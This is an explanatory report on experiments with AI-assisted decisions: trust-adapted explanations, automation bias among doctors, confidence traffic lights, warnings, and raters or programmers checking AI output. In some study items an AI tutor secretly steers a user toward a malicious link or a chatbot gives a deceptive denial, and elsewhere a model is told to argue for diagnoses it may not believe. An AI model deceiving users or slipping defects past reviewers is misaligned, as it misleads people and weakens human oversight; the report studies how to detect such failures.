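Participants could search the web and open links. None of the three forms (shading on words, percentages for each step, and percentages for the whole answer) reliably improved accuracy. Shading made people agree with the AI more often. Percentages for each step did not, but they led people to do less checking of their own. Both kinds of percentage also lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

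More detail about uncertainty therefore did not make people more careful. Perhaps the unshaded words looked certain by contrast, and the percentages made it look as though someone had already checked the answer. The percentages are also based on the probability the model gives each word, not on whether the answer is true. If a model gives the word "listeria" a probability of 0.7, the display shows 30% uncertainty, but a model can give a word a high probability and still be wrong about the medicine. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept such overconfident answers because real models produce them.

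### Adapting the explanation to the user's trust

All these designs show every user the same thing. In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason, computer scientists at the University of Southern California, instead varied the explanation according to how much the user trusted the AI. They argue that users with little trust need reasons to consider the advice, and users with a lot of trust need reasons to doubt it.

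Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. Each person worked through 30 cases. In each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, so the system did not have to estimate it. If the last rating was below 5, the AI's next answer came with reasons in its favour. If the rating was above 8, the next answer came with reasons it might be wrong.

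Doctors' trust in the AI predicted their mistakes. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

When people's trust in a simulated AI was low, reasons supporting its advice cut under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, reasons against the advice cut over-reliance by 10% to 23%. The researchers then repeated the science task with a real language model and 30 people in each group. The table covers cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

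| | Same display throughout | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers right, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The sum of the two error rates also fell, so the adapted explanations did not just reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Timing seems to have mattered too. Doctors who saw supporting reasons with every case became less accurate, and showing reasons against the advice constantly helped less than showing them occasionally. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced errors, without any explanation.

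The explanations can change people's trust, so moments of low or high trust may not be comparable between groups. People whose trust was often very low or very high also count for more in these comparisons. When the researchers averaged results person by person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough such moments to measure under-reliance or over-reliance.

Outside an experiment, few people will rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of who had been right so far. The estimates' correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. None of the five methods detected moments of low or high trust with an F1 score above 0.50. A detector would score roughly that if half its alarms were false and it missed half the real cases. A system that relied on these estimates would often encourage people who already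 trusted it too much.

### Should an AI's candour depend on the user?

One of the study's patients has a hoarse voice, a recent cold and pain in the right tonsil, and the AI diagnoses acute laryngitis. A doctor with low trust in the AI would read that the hoarseness and the cold support the diagnosis. A doctor with high trust would read that the tonsil pain might point to something else. Both statements are useful, but each doctor sees only one, selected according to the doctor's trust rather than the patient's case.

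There is a case for adapting explanations to the user. People have limited attention, and a good supervisor also encourages a hesitant trainee and questions a hasty one. The adapted explanations worked better than showing everyone the same reasons every time.

But low trust is sometimes justified. The simulated AI was wrong about three times in ten, and in one version it was also overconfident. A doctor who doubts a wrong diagnosis would then receive an argument for it. Srinivasan and Thomason had a language model write these arguments and told it to be convincing "even if you don't believe" the diagnosis. They oppose misrepresenting an AI's beliefs and want users to know when a system is tracking their trust, but arguments written this way are hard to reconcile with that position. They also tried telling users that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra work, which did not help.

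They acknowledge that high trust can also be justified if the AI is much more accurate than the user. Giving users reasons to doubt the AI would then mostly lead them away from good advice.

Adaptation also makes the explanations harder to learn from. If reasons against an answer appear because the user's trust is high, their appearance is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The version with a real language model partly avoided this. The model answered each question ten times, gave the majority answer, and showed a reason against it only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer. The objection therefore came from the model's own attempts, and a user could learn that it signals a less certain case.

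A more transparent design would show that disagreement to everyone and use each person's trust only to decide how prominently to display it. These experiments did not test this design, or whether people judged advice better after the adapted explanations stopped.

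## Training, warnings and cues in medical decisions

All 44 doctors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which was more preparation than almost anyone had in the experiments described so far. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors still did considerably worse when the AI's advice contained errors. The same research team later tested whether a coloured rating beside each piece of advice would help, and two researchers in Spain tested plain warnings in a simulated diagnosis task.

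### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the 2025 trial. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT recommendation for any of them. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and left all six unaltered for the rest.

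According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), the doctors' main score covered four tasks: naming three possible diagnoses, listing findings for and against them, choosing the most likely one and proposing up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
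|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These are averages over all six cases. If the errors planted in three cases did not affect the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points on the main score. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among the doctors who read the flawed advice.

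The paper attributes the loss to automation bias, but some of it could come from having less good advice, since the comparison group had good advice on every case. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone, an adjusted gap of 27.5 points. If a doctor in the 2025 trial spotted all three planted errors and then worked those cases out alone, losing 27.5 points on that half of the cases would lower the doctor's average by about 14 points, which is the whole observed loss.

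The match may be a coincidence, since scores with unaltered AI advice differed a good deal between the two trials. The trial had no third group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the loss came from believing the errors and how much from missing good advice. It does show that trained doctors could not make up for flawed advice.

### How to test the training

The trial did not test the course, because both groups had taken it. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or far more. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, say the loss happened "despite prior AI-literacy training", which is accurate but could easily leave a reader thinking that the training had failed. Readers of the earlier trial could make the opposite mistake, because its report presents the high scores of trained doctors with a language model as a sign of the "critical need for AI education",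 although the doctors without the model had been trained too.

To test the course, researchers would have to assign doctors to it at random. The other doctors could spend the same 20 hours on ordinary diagnostic teaching, so that extra practice in diagnosis would not explain a difference between the groups. Every doctor would get some cases with correct advice, some with flawed advice and some with none. The course would succeed if trained doctors did better than the others on cases with flawed advice and no worse on cases with correct advice. A second test some months later would show whether the benefit lasted.

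Such a trial would probably have to be bigger. The 2025 trial was registered with a planned 25 doctors in each group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points. Detecting that a course shrinks the loss by 8 points would take about four times as many doctors, or roughly 200 in all, if separate groups received right and flawed advice, because the trial would compare two differences instead of two averages. Giving every doctor all three kinds of case would reduce that number.

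The overall effect of training also depends on how much of the advice is flawed. Suppose a course raises scores by 10 points on cases with flawed advice, but lowers them by 3 points on the rest because doctors have become warier. If half of the advice is flawed, the average score rises by 3.5 points. If only a tenth is flawed, it falls by 1.7. Extra wariness could do real harm, because doctors in the earlier trial were already leaving good advice unused. The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who were using it.

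### A coloured rating for each case

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group saw the recommendations alone, and the other also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks
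- a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case, based on how confident three language models were, on average, in the recommendation

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. Everyone in this trial had training too, so it tests the cues, not the training.

If the whole gain came from the cases with planted errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases. But some of it could have come from doctors accepting more correct advice when the colour was favourable, and the overall score doesn't separate the two. It also doesn't show whether the doctors got better at judging the advice or just followed the colours. If they just followed the colours, they would do no better than before once the colours were removed, like the people who depended on a separate program to warn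 them about a manipulative chatbot.

The traffic light seems more likely to have helped than the benchmark figure. The figure was the same for every case, so doctors could not use it to identify the three wrong recommendations. It probably also made the advice look more reliable than it was, since half of the recommendations in the trial contained errors.

### When the models share an error

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light would be red if the average confidence fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if the average was 100%, and orange in between. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Since GPT-5.1 was also giving the advice, only two of the three ratings would come from other models.

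The invented ratings below show what could happen when a diagnosis is wrong and the benchmark accuracy is 85%.

| How the models rate a wrong diagnosis | Confidence ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three doubt it | 40, 50, 60 | 50 | Red |
| Only one doubts it | 70, 95, 95 | 87 | Orange |
| None doubts it | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | Green |

Averaging reduces errors specific to individual models, but it can also hide that one model's output differs from the rest. It doesn't correct an error that all the models share, and their agreement then gives the doctor the strongest reassurance about a wrong diagnosis.

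Planted errors are unlikely to cause this problem often. GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made itself, and the other two models were not especially likely to make the same ones. GPT-5.1 is more likely to rate its own mistakes highly, and models trained on similar texts may do the same. The trial may therefore overstate how well the light would catch the errors doctors meet in practice.

Wang and colleagues show that agreement can be misleading. They had a small language model answer medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed straight away on 746 questions, but on 100 of these (13.4%) the shared answer was wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Eight answers from one small model are bound to share more errors than ratings from three large models, so these figures can't be applied directly to the traffic light. But they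 do show that agreement is least reliable on the hardest questions, where doctors most need guidance.

Wang and colleagues also challenged unanimous answers with evidence against them. Depending on the questions, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A rating based on such challenges would provide information that agreement alone can't, though the model kept most of its wrong answers.

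A falsely reassuring cue can be very harmful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations and could change their own. They also rated whether the citations supported the AI's answer. Apparent support was a useful sign overall. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% where they did not. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help.

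When the AI was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, physicians who saw no support for the AI in the citations kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have seen support because the wrong answer had already persuaded them. Even so, the gap is large, and a green light on a wrong diagnosis could have a similar effect.

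Another option is to hide the AI's prediction when it is likely to be unreliable. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this reduced the harm overall but led people to miss more conditions that were present (false negatives).

### Warnings and how to word them

A warning is much cheaper than a course or a panel of models. All the Berlin students received one, so those experiments could not show whether it helped. Vicente and Matute (2026) varied the warning in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.

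Students and online workers played the part of clinicians. They looked for an invented disease in pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, always on the same kind of sample, such as those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they kept repeating its mistake.

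In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The comparison groups read only that such systems can help reduce human error. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

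| Experiment and group | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told that 20% is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told that 80% is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. The first experiment only weakly supports this advice, because results did not differ significantly between the two wordings. The only significant difference between groups was that people who read about the 20% error rate made fewer mistakes than people given no figure, and only in the second half of the period with the AI. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song in which using one wording or the other made no difference.

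The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Warned participants in that experiment still accepted about a third of the AI's wrong recommendations, even though people without AI almost always classified those samples correctly.

It is less clear whether the warning stopped people from repeating the AI's bias. In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, unwarned people made its mistake significantly more often than people who had never had its help. Warned people fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. Vicente and Matute interpret this as protection, which is generous based on that experiment alone. But in all three experiments, people who had read about the risk of error repeated the mistake less often than people who had not, by 12, 14 and 9 percentage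 points. This consistency makes a real benefit likely.

The benefit did not clearly extend to new cases. Some of the later samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither diagnosis was right. In the first two experiments, warnings did not significantly change how often people classified these samples in the direction of the AI's bias.

In the first experiment, participants given no figure for the AI's error rate guessed 22%, closer to the true rate of 17% than either of the other groups, yet they followed its wrong advice the most. They knew roughly how often it failed but seem not to have used this knowledge when examining a sample. A warning may work by prompting people to check the sample rather than by telling them anything new.

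The warnings did not appear to make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, the groups made about the same number of mistakes on samples that the AI labelled correctly. But participants who doubted the AI could check its label by comparing the two colours, which is easier than checking most real diagnoses.

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Vicente and Matute summarise it, developers should design high-risk systems so that human overseers can remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI. If developers only give overseers a general notice, the third experiment suggests that many will still follow wrong advice while it is displayed.

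### When doctors can't see the error

Practising doctors might be harder to mislead than students and online workers. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with doctors they recruited online, but they did not compare any warnings or training. The 105 doctors in the first experiment averaged 13 years' experience. An AI labelled 30 invented patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether that patient had recovered.

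The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors still tended to trust the labels and struggled to learn from the results that the labels were wrong. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the doctors failed to notice that too.

When a doctor acts on a wrong label, the results can make the label look right. Suppose a doctor treats 24 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 12 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates above, about 18 patients in the first group will recover and 12 in the second. The first group seems to respond better to the drug, but only because more of its patients got it.

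This kind of error never shows up in a single case, unlike a missed alarm or a path through a wall. To find it, a doctor would have to compare treated patients across the two labels, then do the same for untreated patients. A warning might prompt a doctor to make these comparisons, but the doctor would also need to keep records and treat enough patients with each label.

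## Checking AI work with help from AI: experiments of 2026

Some people's job is to judge what an AI has produced. Paid raters score a model's answers, and developers use the scores to train later models. Programmers approve code that an AI agent has written. As this output gets longer and harder to check, an obvious remedy is to give reviewers their own AI assistant, but the assistant may make the same mistakes as the AI they are checking.

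Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested the remedy with 416 raters recruited online, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Three raters judged each item without help, three others judged it with one form of help, and three others with a second form. The items included factual questions, reasoning problems, questions about fairness, questions about which reply a user would prefer, and cases where an AI might have been deceptive or about to do something unsafe. The researchers left out test sets that models had almost mastered, because people could add little there. The main results use the most common answer in each group of three raters.

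### A shortlist and a task in steps

In the first form of help, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied a shortlist of up to three possible answers, with a short reason for each. Raters saw the answers in random order and without the model's confidence, so that they would not simply take the one at the top.

In the second form, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, broke each item into smaller questions and answered each one several times. When its answers to a question mostly agreed, it filled in an answer that the rater could change. It left the other questions blank for the rater. It then split the unresolved questions further or combined the answers for the rater to review.

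Splitting the task was meant to direct people's effort to the parts where the model had low confidence, but often there were hardly any. On one set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the steps, and 86.5% of sessions had no blank steps.

### How the average hides the loss

Help made little difference to raters' overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the shortlist and 64.5% with the steps. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, raters' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with the shortlist. On the items that Gemini got wrong, it was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with the steps.

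The overall figure is an average over two kinds of item. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items and wrong on 34.7%. Raters without help were right on 76.3% of the first kind and 36.7% of the second:

(0.653 × 76.3%) + (0.347 × 36.7%) = 49.8% + 12.7% = 62.5%

The same sum for the shortlist gives 61.7%, from very different parts. The table shows both as numbers of right answers per 1,000 items.

| | Without help | With the shortlist |
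|---|---|---|
| On the 653 items Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| On the 347 items Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 items | 625 | 617 |

Raters with the shortlist gave 48 more right answers on items where the model was already right, but 56 fewer on items where it was wrong and they could have corrected it. The loss matters more to anyone who employs people to catch a model's mistakes.

The steps raised overall accuracy because the gain on items Gemini got right outweighed the loss on the rest. A more accurate model would make both forms of help look better. If the rates in the table stayed the same, the shortlist would raise overall accuracy once the model was right on more than about 69% of items. But the improvement would come entirely from people agreeing with the model more often when it was right.

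On one set of items, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a plan. They recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the shortlist and 84.9% with the steps. Raters with help were more accurate on safe plans, so they seem to have been more willing to approve plans in general.

### Did the help cause the loss?

Shi and colleagues compare the results across conditions but do not claim to have established that the help caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate online studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Each form of help also used only one model, so the results do not show whether the form or the model mattered more.

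The comparison is also indirect, because "wrong" refers to the model's answer when it worked alone, while the shortlists and steps came from separate runs and could differ from that answer. On some factual questions, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped raters. This may partly explain why accuracy on one factual set was 26.3 percentage points lower with the shortlist.

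An early mistake in the analysis accounted for most of the steps' apparent advantage on the cultural questions. The program that read people's answers discarded 25.8% of those from raters without help, because the raters had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from raters with the steps, who had less freedom in how to enter their answers. The researchers later corrected the mistake.

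The loss on items the models got wrong is large, and it appears with both forms of help. The help is the most likely cause, but confirming this would require an experiment with random assignment.

### Reasons for the wrong answer

When the model's favourite answer was wrong but the right one was also on the shortlist, raters rarely chose the right one. Of those who picked an answer from the list, 11% picked the right one on a set of deception questions and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Both sets had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. Raters couldn't see which answer the model favoured, so either the model's reasons for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or the same features of the item misled both the model and the raters.

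In one conversation, a chatbot assumed in one answer that the user was male, and then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three raters without help correctly called this deceptive. The shortlist included a reason to call the chatbot not deceptive (its denial was truthful) and a reason to call it deceptive (its earlier reply had implied that the user was male). Two of the three raters who saw the shortlist decided that the chatbot had not been deceptive.

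Splitting a task into steps can make a model's single opinion look like several pieces of evidence. In another example, raters compared two replies to someone worried about how streaming had changed writing. The model wrote in one step that the second reply was more empathetic and in another that it was better overall, so raters saw the same preference twice. All three raters who saw these steps chose the second reply, while the original user and all three raters without help chose the first. The raters had not seen the earlier conversation, so choosing the second reply was not necessarily bad reasoning.

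### An earlier study with less to lose

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) had tested similar help. Participants were given the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, with a brief explanation of each. The comparison covers 122 questions on which the model was least confident. It got 46 right and 76 wrong.

People adopted the model's suggestion in 77% of responses when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The 61% somewhat overstates over-reliance, since 22% of those responses were correct, presumably because the model's second suggestion was sometimes right. People therefore gave a wrong answer suggested by the model in about 48% of responses when the model was wrong.

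Even so, the suggestions did not make people less accurate on questions the model got wrong. People answered 19.3% of those questions correctly without help and 24.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions the model got right, their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%.

The two studies' results may differ because suggestions do the most damage when they replace a correct judgement, and people in the earlier study had fewer correct judgements to replace. They could answer only about a fifth of the questions the model got wrong, whereas Shi's raters could answer more than a third. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different models and questions, and Shi's figures combine three people's answers.

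Xu and colleagues also found that splitting tasks could fail completely. On 17 items, people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, and the combined answer was wrong every time. In one conversation, a tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the item into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson, and none about the tutor's behaviour, so a reviewer could have answered all ten correctly without considering whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In the later study, the model had to explain how each step related to the overall aim.

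### Keeping people's answers separate

Another option is to let people judge without help and have software choose between their answer and the model's. If the software always chose correctly between Sonnet's answers and those of Shi's unaided raters, it would get 78.0% right. With raters who had seen the shortlist, it would get only about 72%, because they were right less often when Sonnet was wrong.

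Actual software fell far short of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. The software usually had to rely on how confident the person and the model were, and a model can have high confidence in a wrong answer.

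The raters could still have helped in principle, because their mistakes overlapped less with either model's than the two models' mistakes did with each other. Choosing perfectly between a model and the raters would have been right on 78% to 79% of test items, compared with 75% for choosing perfectly between the two models. A second model may therefore be a poorer check than a person who is less accurate but makes different mistakes. Shared mistakes are also a reason for caution about ratings that average several models, such as the traffic light in the trial with doctors.

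### More agreement or better judgement?

The acceptance rates that Mishra and colleagues published for the used-car experiment can be used to test whether people became better at judging the AI's advice or just more willing to accept it. Discrimination (d′) and readiness to accept advice (c) can be calculated from these rates, both for people who saw only the AI's overall verdict and for those who also saw the split verdicts with explanations.

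| | Overall verdict only | Split verdicts with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| d′ | 0.462 − 0.156 = 0.31 | 0.752 − 0.375 = 0.38 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.56 |

The values of d′ and c were calculated for this report from the rates that Mishra and colleagues published. Discrimination (d′) is 0.07 higher in the second group, with a margin of error of roughly 0.27 either way even if every decision counts as independent, so it could have improved or declined slightly. The change in c is 0.25, with a margin of about 0.13, so people clearly became more willing to accept advice. Both values of d′ are also low. Zero would mean that people could not tell right advice from wrong at all, and the helpful lesson in the invented example at the start produced 1.68.

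The second group had both split verdicts and explanations. When people with and without explanations are pooled, d′ was 0.30 for those who saw split verdicts and 0.31 for those who did not. Splitting the advice by itself therefore had no measurable effect on discrimination.

Accuracy rose by five points in the original comparison because the AI was right 75% of the time. If it had been right only half the time, accuracy at the same rates would have risen only from 55.8% to 56.4%.

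The shift came from cases where the two partial verdicts agreed. In those cases, showing the verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them changed almost nothing when they disagreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, so even in ordinary use their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers. People also got no feedback, so they could not discover that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

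### Supervising a programming agent

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), reviewers had no list of answers to choose from and had to decide for themselves what to check. The 36 participants, who knew at least basic Python, each supervised an AI agent on six short programming tasks. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and on two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

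Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They missed 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most had not simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the process broke down:

- In 6 cases, people relied on the compulsory checks alone.
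- In 23, they made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, they tested a real risk, but not one connected with the defect.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it.
- In 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

One task was to add up a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero but the code would return the full charge.

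After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done. They fixed 27.8% of silent defects before this feedback and 51.4% after it. They went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92% of cases both before and after, but they produced evidence of the defect in 57.1% of cases, up from 41.7%, and recognised it in 54.3%, up from 30.6%. There was no group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant also said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", and that suspicion might not last in an ordinary job.

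Seeing the agent fail visibly may have helped only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had reviewed one piece of correct code in between. The second figure comes from six people. Overall, the programmers did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). But the Berlin students who had seen an early false diagnosis were still checking more than the others two hours later. Those students knew which readings to open, whereas the programmers had to invent a suitable test each time.

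### What reviewers would have to learn

Nearly all of these programmers checked something, so telling them to check more would not have addressed the main problem. They needed to ask which requirement the passing tests had left out, then find an input that would give a different result if the code got that requirement wrong. A course could teach this with flawed programs by having people write down the result they expect before they run a test. Writing this down might also help those who produced the evidence but overlooked it, as some Berlin students did with their readings. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test such a course.

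General training in checking AI work would not replace knowledge of the subject. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. One participant admitted accepting code after understanding "the expected output but not all of the implementation". Such a person may need to learn when to pass the work to a more skilled reviewer.

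Reviewers would also have to stop using their confidence to decide when they have checked enough. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed after the feedback, from 4.17 to 4.09, even though performance improved. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. People also spent longer on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes), but slower work isn't necessarily better, because finding and fixing a defect itself takes time.

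Raters with an AI assistant also have to keep their own judgement separate from the assistant's. Shi and colleagues suggest having them answer before they see any help. This did not reduce over-reliance in the exercise experiment, but it is still worth testing. They also suggest showing raters evidence without the model's verdict, which led to more appropriate reliance in an earlier fact-checking study they cite. The assistant could then help a rater find a relevant document, but the rater would still have to decide what it proves.

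Any test of such training should also count how often reviewers make correct work worse, since Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often people damaged correct code. The test should include long runs of correct work before a flaw appears, because reviewers of a good AI system will mostly see correct work.
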